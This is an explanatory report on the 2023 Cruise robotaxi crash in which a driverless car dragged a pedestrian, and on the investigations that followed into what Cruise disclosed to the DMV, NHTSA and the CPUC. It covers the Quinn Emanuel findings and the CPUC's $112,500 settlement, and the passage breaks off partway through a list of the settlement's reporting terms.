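# The Cruise disclosure investigations: the Quinn Emanuel report, the California settlement and the federal penalties

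## The crash, the reporting rules and the permit suspension

Cruise, a San Francisco company founded in 2013 and bought by General Motors in 2016, developed and ran driverless taxis. In June 2022 it began charging for rides with no one at the wheel. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian whom another driver had just knocked into its path. The car stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived. Cruise staff briefed several government agencies the next day but did not bring up the dragging themselves in any of those meetings.

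Four inquiries into what Cruise had told its regulators followed. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) made public in January 2024. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies to carry passengers, settled its own case in June. In September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, reached a settlement with Cruise called a consent order, which imposed a penalty and set requirements for the company's future conduct. In November federal prosecutors reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they filed a charge but would not pursue it if Cruise met set terms for a fixed period. Understanding these inquiries requires some knowledge of the crash, the rules on reporting it, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) order that took Cruise's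 driverless cars off the road.

### How the car came to drag her

The most detailed account of the crash comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Its analysis is an appendix to the Quinn Emanuel report, and many passages are blacked out. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and documents and did not guarantee that they were complete, though its engineers also inspected the car and reviewed the recordings frame by frame.

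The car, a converted Chevrolet Bolt nicknamed Panini, was waiting at a red light at Market Street in the right-hand of two lanes. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver was in the lane to its left. The light changed at about 9:29 p.m. and both cars pulled away. On the far side of the intersection, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver fled. The police later cited both the driver and the pedestrian, and judged the driver "most at fault".

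At that moment the Cruise car was doing 17.6 mph and was 2.9 seconds from hitting her too. Its software had correctly identified her as a pedestrian and had been tracking her for more than half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan showed that they might collide. But the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route, and didn't account for where she might end up if the Nissan hit her. So the car kept accelerating, reaching 19.1 mph.

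The pedestrian went over the Nissan's bonnet and roof and landed face down in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before that car hit her. By then its software was identifying her only intermittently. The car braked a quarter of a second before contact because the software detected something ahead that it had not identified. It had slowed only to 18.6 mph when it struck her.

Exponent thought a human driver would probably also have hit her. People typically need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Even a driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but had only 2.9. By these figures, the fastest drivers would have been just 0.2 seconds short and would have been braking for most of the last second. The Cruise car could have avoided her only if it had commanded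 braking by the moment she landed. Braking slightly later might still have reduced the force of the impact, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

The dragging had a separate cause. After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on which side of the car had been hit, which it inferred from where it had last tracked the object. The woman lay so low that the lidar (laser distance) sensors detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to get clear of traffic, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. Pulling over is meant to achieve a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a low-risk state, such as a stop at the roadside, that an automated vehicle should reach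 after a failure or a collision.

The car's left front wheel ran over her as it braked. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, for less than a tenth of a second. It was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover manoeuvre was supposed to end. But Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car set off again, reaching 7.7 mph. Cruise and its regulators usually called this movement the "pullover maneuver" or the "secondary movement".

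A camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The dragging ended because the left rear wheel had turned differently from the others, which the software registered as a malfunction, triggering an immediate stop. The car made its final stop 8.8 seconds after it first touched her.

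Exponent concluded that the root cause of the second movement was the software mistaking the collision for a side impact, and that the map error was a contributing factor. It found no sign of a hardware failure. It also ruled out the software's trouble in recognising her as a person, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing how to respond to a collision. The engineers concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating.

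Cruise could fairly argue that a human driver had caused the crash and that its own car could hardly have avoided the pedestrian, but it could not make the same argument about the dragging. An account that ended at the car's first stop would leave out the part for which Cruise's technology was responsible. The car's cameras recorded that part too, and it appears in a 45-second compilation of nine views, known in the later proceedings as the Full Video.

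### Who regulated what

NHTSA regulates the safety of vehicles and their equipment nationwide. It can demand information from manufacturers, investigate suspected defects and make companies recall unsafe products. Two state agencies issued the permits to run driverless taxis in San Francisco.

The California DMV issued three types of permit, listed in its *Autonomous Vehicle Testing*: testing with a safety driver on board, testing without one, and deployment, which allowed commercial use. To carry passengers, a company that held a DMV permit also needed one from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In 2020, the CPUC required companies in its driverless programme to send it any reports required by DMV rules at the same time as they sent them to the DMV, according to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). San Francisco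 officials had asked the CPUC to make the companies meet safety requirements before expanding in the city, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

Crash reporting rules depended on whether a company was operating under a testing or a deployment permit. A company with a testing permit had to report every crash to the DMV, along with every "disengagement", when the car dropped out of automated mode. A company with a deployment permit had to report neither, according to slides by SFMTA, the city's transport agency. Panini was running under the deployment permit, so Cruise decided that it did not owe the DMV the state's crash form for autonomous vehicles, which has a section for describing what happened. It filed only an insurance form with no room for a narrative. On that reading, Cruise had no crash report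 to copy to the CPUC either. What the DMV learned in the first days would therefore depend on what Cruise staff chose to say and show in meetings and messages.

Those were the rules in 2023. The DMV approved a new set with wider safety and oversight requirements on 28 April 2026 (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

### The federal duty to report

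Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing. In 2021 the agency had issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA explains that its sources of timely crash notices had until then been limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. The version of the order in force when the crash occurred was the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023).

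Under it, a company had to report a crash quickly if two things were true. Its driving system had been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the crash's end, and the crash had killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a "vulnerable road user", a category that takes in pedestrians and cyclists. The timetable had three steps:

- The 1-day report was due within one calendar day after the company received notice of the crash. Notice could come from any source, media reports included, and the clock ran whether or not the company had verified the facts.
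- The 10-day report, an updated version, was due on the tenth day.
- A further update was due by the 15th of the month after any month in which the company received materially new or different information. The later proceedings call this the 30-day report, though the order fixes no 30-day limit. Anything new that Cruise learned in October was due by 15 November.

Each report needed a narrative, which NHTSA's instructions said should describe the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A company that did not yet have all the information had to report what it had and supply the rest later. Every update had to be complete in itself, so a company could not just refer back to an earlier filing. A company that discovered a mistake was to contact NHTSA as soon as possible. Failure to report "timely, fully, or truthfully" could cost up to $26,315 per violation per day, with a maximum of $131,564,183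 for a related series of violations.

Cruise's 1-day and 10-day reports omitted the 20-foot drag, though the word "post-crash" is hard to read as excluding it. That omission led to the federal penalties.

### The suspension of 24 October

Three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) covered the deployment permit, and a companion order (California DMV, 2023) covered the driverless testing permit. In both, the DMV wrote that Cruise representatives met with it and the California Highway Patrol on 3 October and showed them a video that ended at the car's first stop. According to the DMV, nobody from Cruise mentioned any further movement. The DMV said it learned of the movement from another government agency, asked for the longer footage, and received it on 13 October.

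Each order had one ground about how the car behaved and one about what Cruise disclosed, but the legal tests differed between the permits.

| Permit | Ground about the car's behaviour | Ground about disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles "are not safe for the public's operation" (section 228.20(b)(6)) | The manufacturer "has misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology (section 228.20(b)(3)) |
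| Driverless testing | A practice such that "immediate suspension is required for the safety of persons" on the road (section 227.42(c)) | An "act or omission" that makes testing "an unreasonable risk to the public" (section 227.42(b)(5)) |

The DMV faulted the car for moving off with the woman underneath it, not for hitting her. In the DMV's view, this raised the risk of further injury and suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. Cruise did not contest those facts, and it acknowledged in a blog post the same day that the car had pulled her forward about 20 feet.

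The disclosure ground remains in dispute because Cruise employees maintained that they had played the DMV the Full Video. The DMV described Cruise's silence and a video that ended too soon. The testing rule explicitly covers omissions, but the deployment rule refers to misrepresentation, so the DMV had to treat Cruise's silence as a misrepresentation to apply that rule. Neither provision, as the DMV quoted it, mentions intent, so the DMV could act without deciding whether Cruise's staff meant to mislead anyone, a question that Quinn Emanuel examined at length.

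Cruise could request a hearing within five days for the deployment permit and within 60 for the testing permit, but a request would not pause the suspension. The suspension had "no set time" to end, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), and Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Without the two suspended DMV permits, Cruise also lost its authority from the CPUC to carry passengers in driverless cars.

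To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. The DMV's list of requirements, reproduced in the Quinn Emanuel report, included a root-cause analysis of the crash, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, new safety procedures and training for encounters with vulnerable road users, and an analysis of whether the car's actions after its complete stop posed an unreasonable risk. The DMV also asked for a detailed explanation of why Cruise had not at first shared "complete and unedited incident data", a description of the procedures it had changed so that it would share such data in future, and copies of everything it had given NHTSA.

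### The recall and the private settlement

By then NHTSA had opened its own investigation. It began on 16 October, after two crash reports and two incidents that had become public, and examined whether Cruise's cars were taking enough care around pedestrians. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October and a week later recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gave the same explanation that Exponent would reach in December, that the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a lateral one. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the new software.

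Cruise also estimated that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported. Cruise's cars had driven a total of a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance would be about 40 percent if the true rate were one in 10 million miles, and about 5 percent if it were one in 100 million. The crash is therefore more consistent with the higher rate, though a single event cannot establish the true one.

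The recall addressed only what the cars did after a collision. To assess whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, investigators reviewed 2,759 reports and found five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the Cruise car had taken avoiding action. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed the case on 14 January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise had since stopped operating, and contains no ruling on whether the cars were cautious enough.

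Cruise also settled privately with the injured woman. Fortune (2024) first reported the settlement, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the deal who put the amount between $8 million and $12 million. Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement* (2024) then reported the same from its own source.

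## What the Quinn Emanuel report found

On the day of the suspension, Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, warned a colleague that a fight with the DMV would be hard to win. He wrote that the DMV had credibility and that nobody would trust Cruise's own employees about what they had shown DMV officials. He proposed that an outside firm review the events and write a report. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day, 25 October. The firm represented Cruise, its holding company and General Motors, and Cruise paid for the work, according to Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*. Bleich had been in the disputed DMV meeting, so the firm had to examine his conduct too.

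### Remit and method

The lawyers investigated what Cruise had told regulators and other officials about the crash. They also looked at what the company had told reporters, because its worries about the press had shaped what it said to the government. Their assignment did not cover the safety of the cars.

Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel unlimited access to its staff and records. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, some more than once. It did not interview any regulators or city officials, so for most of what happened in the meetings it relied on the memories, notes and messages of people who worked for Cruise. Where memories conflicted, the firm sometimes had to judge which account the evidence better supported, and it gave particular weight to documents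 written at the time.

Cruise laid off about a quarter of its workforce on 14 December, during the review. Some of those laid off, including contractors who had been at the crash scene, then declined interviews or did not reply. The lawyers did not consider the missing interviews essential. They were still reviewing documents when Cruise released the report on 25 January 2024, and they warned that new facts might change it.

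### What Cruise knew overnight

Contractors saw signs of the dragging first. One who went to the scene found blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped, and photographed the trail. At Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, one operator had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Cruise recorded the operators' accounts in an internal review a week later, but the lawyers learned of these two operators only after the layoffs and never spoke to them.

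Meanwhile, Cruise's employees had gathered in an online "war room", which more than 200 people joined that night or the next day. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, arrived around midnight. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and the group soon focused almost entirely on correcting them. The longest video the group had was a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first and ended before the dragging. Vogt wanted to show the press only the four seconds covering the Nissan's impact. David Estrada, who ran government affairs, suggested a similarly short clip for regulators, but two of his staff argued for the whole 14 seconds. None of them yet knew about the dragging.

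The Full Video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody posted it in the war room until 6:28 because Cruise's system notified staff only once it had processed all of the car's data.

At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity, using data from the remote assistance centre, wrote in the war room's Slack channel that the car had driven on for another one or two car lengths. The channel had 77 employees in it. He replied "I believe so" when a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was underneath the car as it moved.

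The lawyers identified no Cruise employee who had looked at that data before him. Philip Koopman, who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that this finding is easy to misread because the centre's operators were contractors, not employees. Koopman (2024) writes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remote team "seemed to know of the dragging essentially immediately". The same caution applies to the lawyers' finding that there was no "conclusive evidence" that any employee knew of the dragging on the night of the crash.

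The engineer raised the movement at a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. At 6:25 the chief operating officer, Gil West, told six other senior leaders about it, including Vogt, who in reply suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place. The senior leadership team met at 6:45 and discussed the dragging. It decided not to change the company's press statement or show reporters the Full Video.

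### Four briefings

Cruise briefed four sets of officials that day, and the same engineer showed the video to all of them. Staff were to summarise the crash, play the Full Video and wait for questions. Several employees told the lawyers that "the video speaks for itself". For this plan to work, officials had to notice something visible in one of nine silent camera views, understand that a woman was under the car, and ask about it.

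The first briefing was for the mayor's transport adviser. The Quinn Emanuel report gives the time as 9:05 a.m. in one passage and 10:05 in another. The later time is more likely, because the engineer was helping to prepare for the NHTSA meeting at 9:05. The connection was poor. The vice-president for government affairs, who was also presenting, said she first noticed the car move again during this briefing. She recalled that the adviser noticed it too but did not ask about the dragging.

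Cruise's call with NHTSA began at 10:30. The agency had already emailed to ask how the car had moved "following impact", and whether Cruise's system or its remote staff could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. In the preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said that Cruise would need to explain it. The team had drafted an answer, but nobody gave it on the call. The video kept freezing or going blank over the engineer's home internet connection, and at least two people recalled that he also paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. The U.S. Attorney's Office later wrote in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the part showing the dragging also did not play.

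One exchange may have made things worse. Someone said that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath, though attendees disagreed about whether the engineer or a NHTSA official said it first. The remark was probably about keeping the car still while rescuers freed her, but no one from Cruise added that the car had moved with her underneath.

The DMV and the California Highway Patrol joined at 11:30. Cruise's talking points for this meeting left out the dragging, although two of the people preparing for it had discussed the dragging two hours earlier, when preparing for the NHTSA meeting. Cruise's staff said that the connection failed again, and some also said that officials had looked away in shock. Bleich, who was in the room with the DMV's director, said that he had watched the officials instead of the screen and left without knowing about the dragging.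 Two attendees recalled the engineer saying that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". The lawyers pointed out that nobody would have learned from this that a woman was underneath the car.

At 3:30 p.m. Cruise met the city's transport, police and fire agencies, and this time the video played properly. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. The group watched the video as many as six times. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the Full Video, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

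The better connection clearly helped, but the audience was different too. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that the city's emergency responders regularly analyse crashes and had probably inferred the dragging from the evidence on the road. They also had no power over Cruise's permits. The mayor's adviser apparently saw the car move again and still did not ask about the dragging, so clear video would not necessarily have been enough. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise should have described the dragging aloud in every meeting, however well the video played.

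### Which video the DMV saw

The DMV maintained that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. One Cruise employee who attended the meeting agreed, but all the others told the lawyers that the engineer had shown the Full Video.

The documents do not show which version of the video the engineer played at the meeting. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip, not the Full Video. Notes taken at the time recorded that he had played the video "a couple times" but did not mention connection problems, though he apologised for "the bandwidth issues" in a message straight afterwards. Cruise's security analysts examined his computer. They found that he had the Full Video and shorter versions, and that he had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not tell which version he had played. He said his media player's history listed only the Full Video, but he could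 not remember whether he had used that player or a web browser.

On 10 October, the DMV asked Cruise for longer footage with nine camera views. At a meeting on 13 October, Cruise showed a newly made nine-minute recording with only six views. It left out the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the movement most clearly. An official objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked where the nine-camera view was. Cruise uploaded the Full Video that day.

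The 12-second and 14-second clips also had nine views, so that objection does not confirm Cruise's account. The 12-second clip is unlikely to have been the video played, because it ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and the DMV remembered seeing the car brake and stop. A Full Video that froze partway would fit what both sides remembered. Quinn Emanuel similarly thought that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the Full Video, and that there was a "significant likelihood" that officials could not see the dragging.

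### The statement to reporters

Shortly after midnight on 3 October, Cruise's communications staff drafted background points for the press, including a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They did not yet know this was wrong. Senior members of the team knew by the end of the 6:45 leadership meeting, but staff kept giving the statement to reporters well into the afternoon. CNBC, ABC News and others published versions of it. Staff also kept showing journalists a 21-second video that stopped at the point of impact.

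The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Another employee told the lawyers that leaders had feared losing credibility if they edited a statement they had already agreed on. On 5 October a *Forbes* reporter asked Cruise about a claim by a San Francisco politician, Aaron Peskin, that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise chose not to answer because it wanted to avoid another round of coverage. The next day *Forbes* ran the story, which was apparently the first public report of the dragging. The "complete stop" line stayed in Cruise's notes until 13 October, when a lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

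Quinn Emanuel called this conduct inappropriate and said the media's complaints about being misled were legitimate. The firm's better-known conclusion about intent applies only to what Cruise told regulators.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead its regulators?

The firm found that the evidence reviewed so far "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees intentionally sought to mislead regulators. Some reporters overstated this. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) said the firm found that staff "didn't intentionally deceive or mislead regulators", and Welch reported it in much the same way. But a lack of proof doesn't rule out intent, especially when the review heard from only one side of the meetings.

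The reporters' mistake is understandable, because the lawyers sometimes went further too. They wrote that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging and had tried to show the Full Video "in good faith". Those positive findings about intent need their own evidence.

For the NHTSA meeting, that evidence is fairly good. The team chose the Full Video beforehand because it did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". Afterwards, one of Cruise's lawyers wrote privately to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, that Cruise would send the complete version, and that he expected questions about it. It's hard to see why he would have written that if the aim was to keep the agency from finding out about the movement. Cruise sent the complete video at 1:40 p.m., less than three hours after NHTSA had provided an upload link.

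The lawyers also thought it implausible that Cruise would hide from the DMV what it had given to NHTSA and shown to the city. This is a good argument against a plan to keep the dragging secret permanently. It's weaker against the possibility that staff were willing to answer questions but hoped nobody would ask. NHTSA had requested the video, and city officials brought up the dragging themselves, so neither case shows that Cruise would have volunteered the information.

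Most of the evidence on the other side concerns how staff reacted after realising that regulators had missed the dragging. One interviewee had heard second-hand that a colleague at the DMV meeting called Cruise "kind of lucky they didn't ask", and another had heard, also second-hand, that the same colleague said "we dodged a bullet". Koopman describes relief as Cruise's general attitude, whereas Quinn Emanuel attributed it to two senior employees and argued that it does not prove they had intended to deceive regulators.

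That is true, but people who had no plan to mislead anyone in the morning could still have decided later not to correct a false impression. At 12:13 p.m. the deputy general counsel, who had attended both the NHTSA and DMV meetings, wrote that no regulator had really "clued in" to the car's movement after it ran over the pedestrian. She called this a "bigger concern", which sounds more like worry than relief, but it shows that a senior lawyer had recognised the problem within minutes of the DMV meeting. Around the same time, engineers showed the crisis team and the senior leaders a chart of the car's movements, including the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that staff should then have gone back to NHTSA and the DMV, and that nobody took any corrective step. It blamed this largely on poor leadership, poor coordination and the preoccupation with the press. That may well be right, but the firm gave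 little reason for ruling out a deliberate choice, at least in the case of the DMV, which did not receive the Full Video for another ten days.

Quinn Emanuel also left at least one conflict unresolved. It accepted that the vice-president for government affairs went into the morning's briefings unaware of the dragging, yet listed her as attending the 6:00 a.m. meeting where it was discussed. She may have missed that part of the call. Koopman recommends assuming that the report is written to show Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company wanted to win back trust. That is a sensible way to treat its conclusions, though the report also contains most of the evidence against Cruise.

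In a statement released with the report, Cruise said the finding on intent applied to its "oral briefings on October 3". That description does not cover written reports, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to the U.S. Attorney's Office that it had given NHTSA a false written report with intent to influence the agency's investigation.

### Leadership, recommendations and departures

Quinn Emanuel was much firmer about Cruise's management, writing that there had been "no captain of the ship". Different people attended different briefings, some without having seen the Full Video, and no senior leader brought the teams together afterwards to compare what officials had asked. Vogt and West disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash. The lawyers also described an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. This fits earlier accounts of Vogt's leadership. Two unnamed people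 told Welch that Vogt had said Cruise needed to stand up to regulators as Elon Musk does.

The firm recommended a small regulatory team reporting directly to the chief executive, with oversight from the board, and a smaller crisis team that would stay in place until a crisis was over. It advised Cruise to question remote operators and people at the scene promptly, and to consider hiring investigators or former police officers. A regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or a chief safety officer would have to approve every crash report, and Cruise would file corrections as it learned more.

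Many of the people involved had already left. Vogt resigned in November. Cruise said nine more people left in December because of its "deficient response", including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. It said its chief product officer and head of communications had also left. The lawyers counted 11 departures among a narrower group, the staff directly or indirectly involved in briefing regulators. General Motors sent its own executives to support the legal, government affairs and communications teams.

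Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions and promised to act on all its recommendations. It also disclosed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had opened their own inquiries.

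## The California Public Utilities Commission case and settlement

On 3 October, a Cruise employee telephoned a CPUC analyst instead of giving the agency a video briefing. Two months later, that call was central to a case against the company. On 1 December 2023, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma and Administrative Law Judge Robert Mason issued an order to show cause, which required Cruise to explain why the CPUC should not penalise it. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), they alleged that Cruise had withheld a full account of the crash for 15 days and had then misled the public about how forthcoming it had been.

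### The call and the data request

Jose Alvarado, a government affairs manager, was Cruise's main contact with the CPUC. He texted the CPUC analyst Ashlyn Kong about the crash at 12:46 a.m. and called her at about 12:30 p.m., after a flight. By then Cruise's deputy general counsel had realised that other regulators had missed the dragging, but the talking points that the government affairs team had approved did not mention it, and Alvarado kept to them.

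In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023) swore that Alvarado told her the car had "immediately stopped" and contacted remote assistance, and that he neither showed nor offered her any video. Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he offered to play the Full Video and warned her that it was difficult to watch. He said she declined and asked whether there had been a passenger in the car.

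The Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise released contains two internal exchanges that support Alvarado's account. On 10 October a Cruise lawyer wanted to confirm that the company had shown the CPUC the video, and the vice-president for government affairs replied that "we offered but did not screen share". On 24 October she asked Alvarado whether Cruise had proactively shared the video with the agency, and he answered, "No, we didn't share, but we did offer." Both exchanges came before the CPUC had accused Cruise of anything, which counts in his favour. But Alvarado was probably the source of both statements, so they show only that he was giving colleagues this account early on. He may also have mentioned a video in a way that Kong didn't take as an offer.

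Two days after the call, Bezawit Dilgassa of the CPUC's enforcement branch sent Cruise a formal request for information and video, with a deadline of 19 October. On 11 October, the DMV told Kong that it was trying to get a longer video. At a regular meeting on 18 October, she asked whether Cruise had any more relevant information about the crash. Alvarado said a video was on its way and, by her account, still did not mention the dragging. *Forbes* had reported the dragging 12 days earlier, and the DMV had held the Full Video since 13 October.

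Dilgassa (2023), in *Declaration of Bezawit Dilgassa*, swore that Cruise had never proactively shared or offered her any footage. Cruise sent the CPUC the Full Video on 19 October, the day it was due, but its written answers still did not say that the car had dragged anyone. They described the car as seeking a minimal risk condition "by pulling out of the lane before coming to its final stop position". Quinn Emanuel considered these answers incomplete, but Shiroma and Mason treated the video as a full account and ended their 15-day count on 18 October.

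Kong had been left with a false picture of the crash since 3 October, and another phone call would have corrected it. Cruise could reply that it met the deadline the CPUC itself had set, but that would answer only a complaint about lateness, not the complaint that Kong had been left misinformed.

### Misleading by omission

Shiroma and Mason had two legal grounds for the first allegation. One was the CPUC's rule that companies send it a copy of any report the DMV requires. They reasoned that because the DMV had found Cruise's disclosure inadequate, Cruise had broken the CPUC's rule. This was the weaker ground because the DMV provision they cited concerns testing, whereas the car was running under a deployment permit, which Cruise believed did not require a crash report.

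The other ground was Rule 1.1 of the CPUC's rules of practice, under which anyone who "transacts business with the Commission" agrees "never to mislead the Commission or its ...". On Shiroma and Mason's reading, a company can break this rule by leaving out facts that the agency needs to understand an event it regulates, even though the rule doesn't mention omissions. The word "artifice" suggests a deliberate trick, but they cited earlier CPUC decisions and a California court case involving the utility Pacific Gas & Electric for the principle that a breach does not require intent.

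This test depends on the impression the regulator is left with. The car did stop for an instant, but anyone told only that it stopped would assume it had stayed where it was.

The dispute over whether Alvarado offered the video matters less because Kong had no reason to check it for further movement when Cruise had just told her that the car had stopped. Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent also does little to help Cruise. According to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024), Cruise conceded at a February 2024 hearing that good faith was irrelevant to whether it had broken Rule 1.1.

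The second allegation concerned the blog post that Cruise published on 24 October, the day the DMV suspended its permits. Cruise wrote that it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, "including the full video". This was untrue with respect to the CPUC under either account of the phone call. Alvarado had told the vice-president that same day that Cruise had not shared the video. Cruise later took the post down, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*.

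The allegation about the blog post had stronger support in the facts than in the law. In their questions for the hearing, Shiroma and Mason applied Rule 1.1 to Cruise's failure to disclose the details of the crash. For the blog post, they listed only statutes on the CPUC's penalties and general powers and did not identify a rule about what companies may tell the public.

### From $75,000 to $112,500

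The order required Cruise to appear at an evidentiary hearing on 6 February 2024, where its representatives would answer questions under oath. On 5 January Cruise (2024) asked for mediation instead and offered to pay $75,000 and report more data. It acknowledged that its representatives' actions had "raised concerns" about whether it had given the CPUC accurate, complete and timely information, but did not admit breaking any rule.

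Mason refused mediation a week later. He wrote in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024) that Cruise was the only party to the case, so it would be "negotiating against and with itself". He postponed the evidentiary hearing and used the February date to examine the offer. He also told Cruise to explain why it should not pay $112,500 or some other amount.

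At the hearing, Mason spent an hour asking whether the settlement was reasonable, lawful and in the public interest. Local News Matters reported that he compared Cruise's behavior toward the CPUC to that of Eddie Haskell, a character in the television comedy *Leave It to Beaver* who smiles broadly while telling half the truth. The CPUC could already demand much of the data Cruise was offering, but Craig Glidden, Cruise's president, argued that the company would now provide it without being asked. When Mason said it was unclear why Cruise should pay less than $112,500, Glidden immediately raised the offer to that amount.

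Cruise also argued that a settlement would avoid long and costly litigation. Mason doubted that, saying, "I think the facts are pretty much straightforward." Yet when he approved the settlement on 20 June, one of the reasons he gave was that CPUC staff could focus on overseeing Cruise instead of on "potentially protracted litigation", as quoted by SFist, a local news site.

A presiding officer's decision approved the settlement by accepting Cruise's modified terms, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Monthly Activity Report* (2024). The five commissioners met the same day, but the commission's *Results of Commission Meeting* (2024) lists only one decision for this proceeding, a separate one that extended a deadline.

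Neither the staff's summary nor SFist's account of Mason's ruling mentions a finding that Cruise broke Rule 1.1. SFist wrote that Cruise had admitted withholding evidence. In its papers for the February hearing, Cruise did express remorse for failing to "affirmatively tell" the CPUC about the dragging, but this conceded an omission, not a violation.

### Was it the maximum?

Claims Journal (2024) reported that the CPUC called $112,500 the maximum allowable penalty, calculated as $7,500 for each of 15 days. But the order to show cause had cited three statutes with different limits.

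| Section of the Public Utilities Code | Whom it covers | Amount per offence | Most for one offence continuing for 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5378(b) | Holders of passenger-carrier permits, as an alternative to suspending or revoking the permit | Up to $7,500 | $112,500 |
| 5411 | Charter-party carriers, the category that includes Cruise | $1,000 to $5,000 | $75,000 |
| 2107 | Public utilities, where the law provides no other penalty | $500 to $100,000 | $1.5 million |

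The highest figure matches an Associated Press estimate of about $1.5 million that Fortune (2023) published a few days after the order. The CPUC would have had trouble defending a penalty that large, because the law provides other penalties for carriers like Cruise. But Mason had not ruled it out, since he had asked in January why Cruise should not pay an amount based on section 2107.

Even under section 5378(b) alone, $112,500 was the maximum only for a single offence lasting 15 days. The CPUC counted one offence, although Shiroma and Mason had asked whether there were several, and the blog post could have counted as another. Their count of 15 days also favoured Cruise, since 3 to 18 October is 16 days if both dates are included, which would raise the maximum to $120,000.

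Cruise did not explain in its offer how it arrived at the original $75,000. That amount equals 15 days at $5,000 a day, the limit in section 5411, or ten days at $7,500 a day.

### The reporting terms and San Francisco's objections

The other terms addressed the gap in the state's crash reporting that had left the CPUC dependent on a phone call. Under its offer, Cruise would send the CPUC:

- its federal crash reports on collisions in California, at the same time as it sent them to NHTSA;
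- a report modelled on the DMV's crash form for any collision involving a car on a deployment permit that caused injury, death or property damage;
- a monthly list of cars on deployment permits that had stopped in a minimal risk condition and that staff had to retrieve because they were blocking a lane or were close to a rail crossing;
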